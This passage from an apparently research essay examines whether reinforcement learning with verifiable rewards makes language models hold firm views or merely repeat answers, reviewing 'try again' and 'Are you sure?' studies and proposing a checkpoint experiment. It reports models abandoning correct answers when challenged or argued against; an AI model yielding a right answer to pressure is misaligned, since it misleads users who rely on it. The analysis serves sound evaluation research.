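After training, agreement among models that read the DeepSeek model's reasoning more than tripled to 0.39, while their accuracy stayed flat. Two models can't agree on the right answer more often than they are right, so at least 0.10 of that 0.39 must come from matching wrong answers. If a trained model's own runs follow similar reasoning, that reasoning could also lead them to the same answer more often without making them more accurate.

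### "Try again" and "Are you sure?"

A model with a firm view should usually keep a right answer when challenged and give up a wrong one more readily. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning*, tested how readily a model gives up wrong answers before and after reinforcement learning. They told the model to try again after each wrong answer, then measured the share of its answers that were distinct.

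| Trained version | Algorithm | Different answers, base | Different answers, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion parameters | DAPO | 78.0% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | PPO | 57.6% | 51.7% |
| 1.5 billion | Dr. GRPO | 38.0% | 15.4% |
| 0.5 billion | GRPO | 34.0% | 24.3% |

The trained models repeated their earlier answers more in all four cases, even after feedback that those answers were wrong. This is some of the most direct evidence against the firm-view account. But the models had trained only on single questions, so they may have been copying an earlier answer from the conversation instead of reaching it again.

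Liu and colleagues also trained their own 3-billion-parameter model. In about 70% of the cases where it failed five times in a row, it gave the same wrong answer every time. They report no equivalent figure for the base model. Counting only these failures also makes repetition look more common, because it leaves out any case where the model switched to the right answer.

One of their examples also raises doubts about the marking. The model had to find a missing number, X, in a repeating pattern of letter values. After training, it answered 2 five times, with nearly the same reasoning each time. Before training, it answered 2, 0, −1, 1 and −1, and the program marked all five wrong. But the correct answer is 1. The program may have rejected the fourth response because the model wrote "X = 1" instead of "1". The untrained model then changed its correct answer to −1.

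Training can reduce the repetition. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the 3-billion-parameter model's success rate within five tries was 75.2% before any reinforcement learning, 66.8% after ordinary single-question training on mathematics, and 85.2% when Liu and colleagues included "try again" conversations in training. MMLU questions have four options, so a model that never repeated a rejected option would always succeed by the fourth try. The 7-billion-parameter model's success rate didn't fall after ordinary training.

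Other studies challenge right answers as well as wrong ones. *Certainty robustness* (2026) asked "Are you sure?" after each answer to 200 mathematics and reasoning questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5's number of right answers rose only from 131 to 132, because it corrected 10 of its 69 wrong answers but abandoned 9 of its 131 right ones. It therefore gave up at least 14% of its wrong answers but only 7% of its right ones, as one would expect if it held the wrong ones less firmly.

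*Who Flips?* (2026) gave models arguments against correct answers and found that they changed their answers less often in mathematics than on moral or legal topics. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026), which mostly studied Qwen3 models, some written reasoning stayed correct under pressure while the final answer became wrong. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) found that models' confidence barely predicted whether their answers were correct (AUROC 0.57). These studies tested only finished models, so their results can't isolate the effect of RLVR.

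### An experiment to separate the accounts

The studies above each change one thing and use different models and questions. A single experiment could compare the two accounts more directly by using the same questions to test checkpoints from before, during and after one RLVR run. The middle checkpoint would show whether agreement keeps rising after accuracy has levelled off.

Each question needs a checkable answer and several paraphrases, and a person should confirm that the paraphrases ask the same thing. The questions must also be absent from the training data. For example, *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) removed every problem whose statement matched one in the known training sets, which left 1,264 problems.

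For each wording, researchers would draw 64 runs from every checkpoint at a fixed temperature. For every checkpoint except the base model, they would draw another 64 at a temperature where the checkpoint's token entropy matches the base model's. With 300 questions and five wordings each, this takes 480,000 runs. They should count unreadable answers separately.

If answer i has probability p_i under one wording and q_i under another, then

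agreement across the two paraphrases = Σ p_i q_i

If answers are sampled independently, the chance that answers to two different wordings match can't exceed the average chance that two answers to the same wording match. The gap is ½ Σ (p_i − q_i)², where p_i and q_i are the probabilities of answer i under each wording. It is zero only if both wordings produce the same distribution of answers.

For the last measure, researchers would give every checkpoint several opening calculations taken from the base model's runs, plus the trained model's usual opening as a control. They would count only runs that continue the supplied approach, then compare the final answers, including wrong ones, across openings.

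The next table gives the predictions for questions with similar accuracy before and after training. Measuring agreement among wrong runs also requires that these questions still have wrong runs at every checkpoint.

| Measure | If training produces a firm view | If training collapses sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Overall agreement, fixed temperature | Rises | Rises |
| Overall agreement, matched entropy | Stays near its new level | Falls back towards the base model's level |
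| Agreement among wrong runs | Stays about the same or falls | Rises |
| Agreement across paraphrases | Rises about as much as overall agreement | Rises less, so the gap widens |
| Agreement across supplied openings | Rises where the usual answer is right, but not where it is wrong | Rises little, because the answer depends on the opening |

No single row of the table is enough to distinguish a firm view from collapsed sampling. Matching entropy may restore variety only in wording, so agreement that stays high is weak evidence of a firm view. A collapsed model might also use the same faulty method for every paraphrase and show no gap between wordings. In that case, the wrong runs and the supplied openings could reveal the problem. Training might produce firm views on some questions and collapsed sampling on others, so researchers should report results by question as well as on average.

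Here is an invented question: "A straight fence is 60 metres long, with a post every 5 metres, including one at each end. How many posts are there?" The answer is 13, and the tempting mistake is 12. Suppose that under the original wording and two paraphrases, a trained model answers 13 with probability 0.947 and 12 otherwise. Suppose also that under a third paraphrase, these probabilities are reversed.

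Agreement within each wording is 0.947² + 0.053², or 0.9. In three of the six pairs of wordings, 13 is the most likely answer to both, and agreement is again 0.9. In the other three, the most likely answers differ, and agreement is 0.1. Average agreement across paraphrases is therefore 0.5.

The model's answer to this question is unstable, because rewording the question without changing its meaning reverses the answer. A user who saw only the third paraphrase would find the same 0.9 agreement, but on the wrong answer.

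Whether RLVR caused the sensitivity to wording depends on the base model. If the base model's agreement was 0.40 within a wording and 0.35 across paraphrases, training raised agreement by 0.50 within a wording but only 0.15 across paraphrases, so most of the gain did not carry over to paraphrases. That would support the collapsed-sampling account. If the base model's figures were 0.55 and 0.15, the gap was already 0.40 and training raised both by 0.35. The model would then have inherited its sensitivity to wording, and RLVR would have made its answers more alike without worsening that sensitivity.
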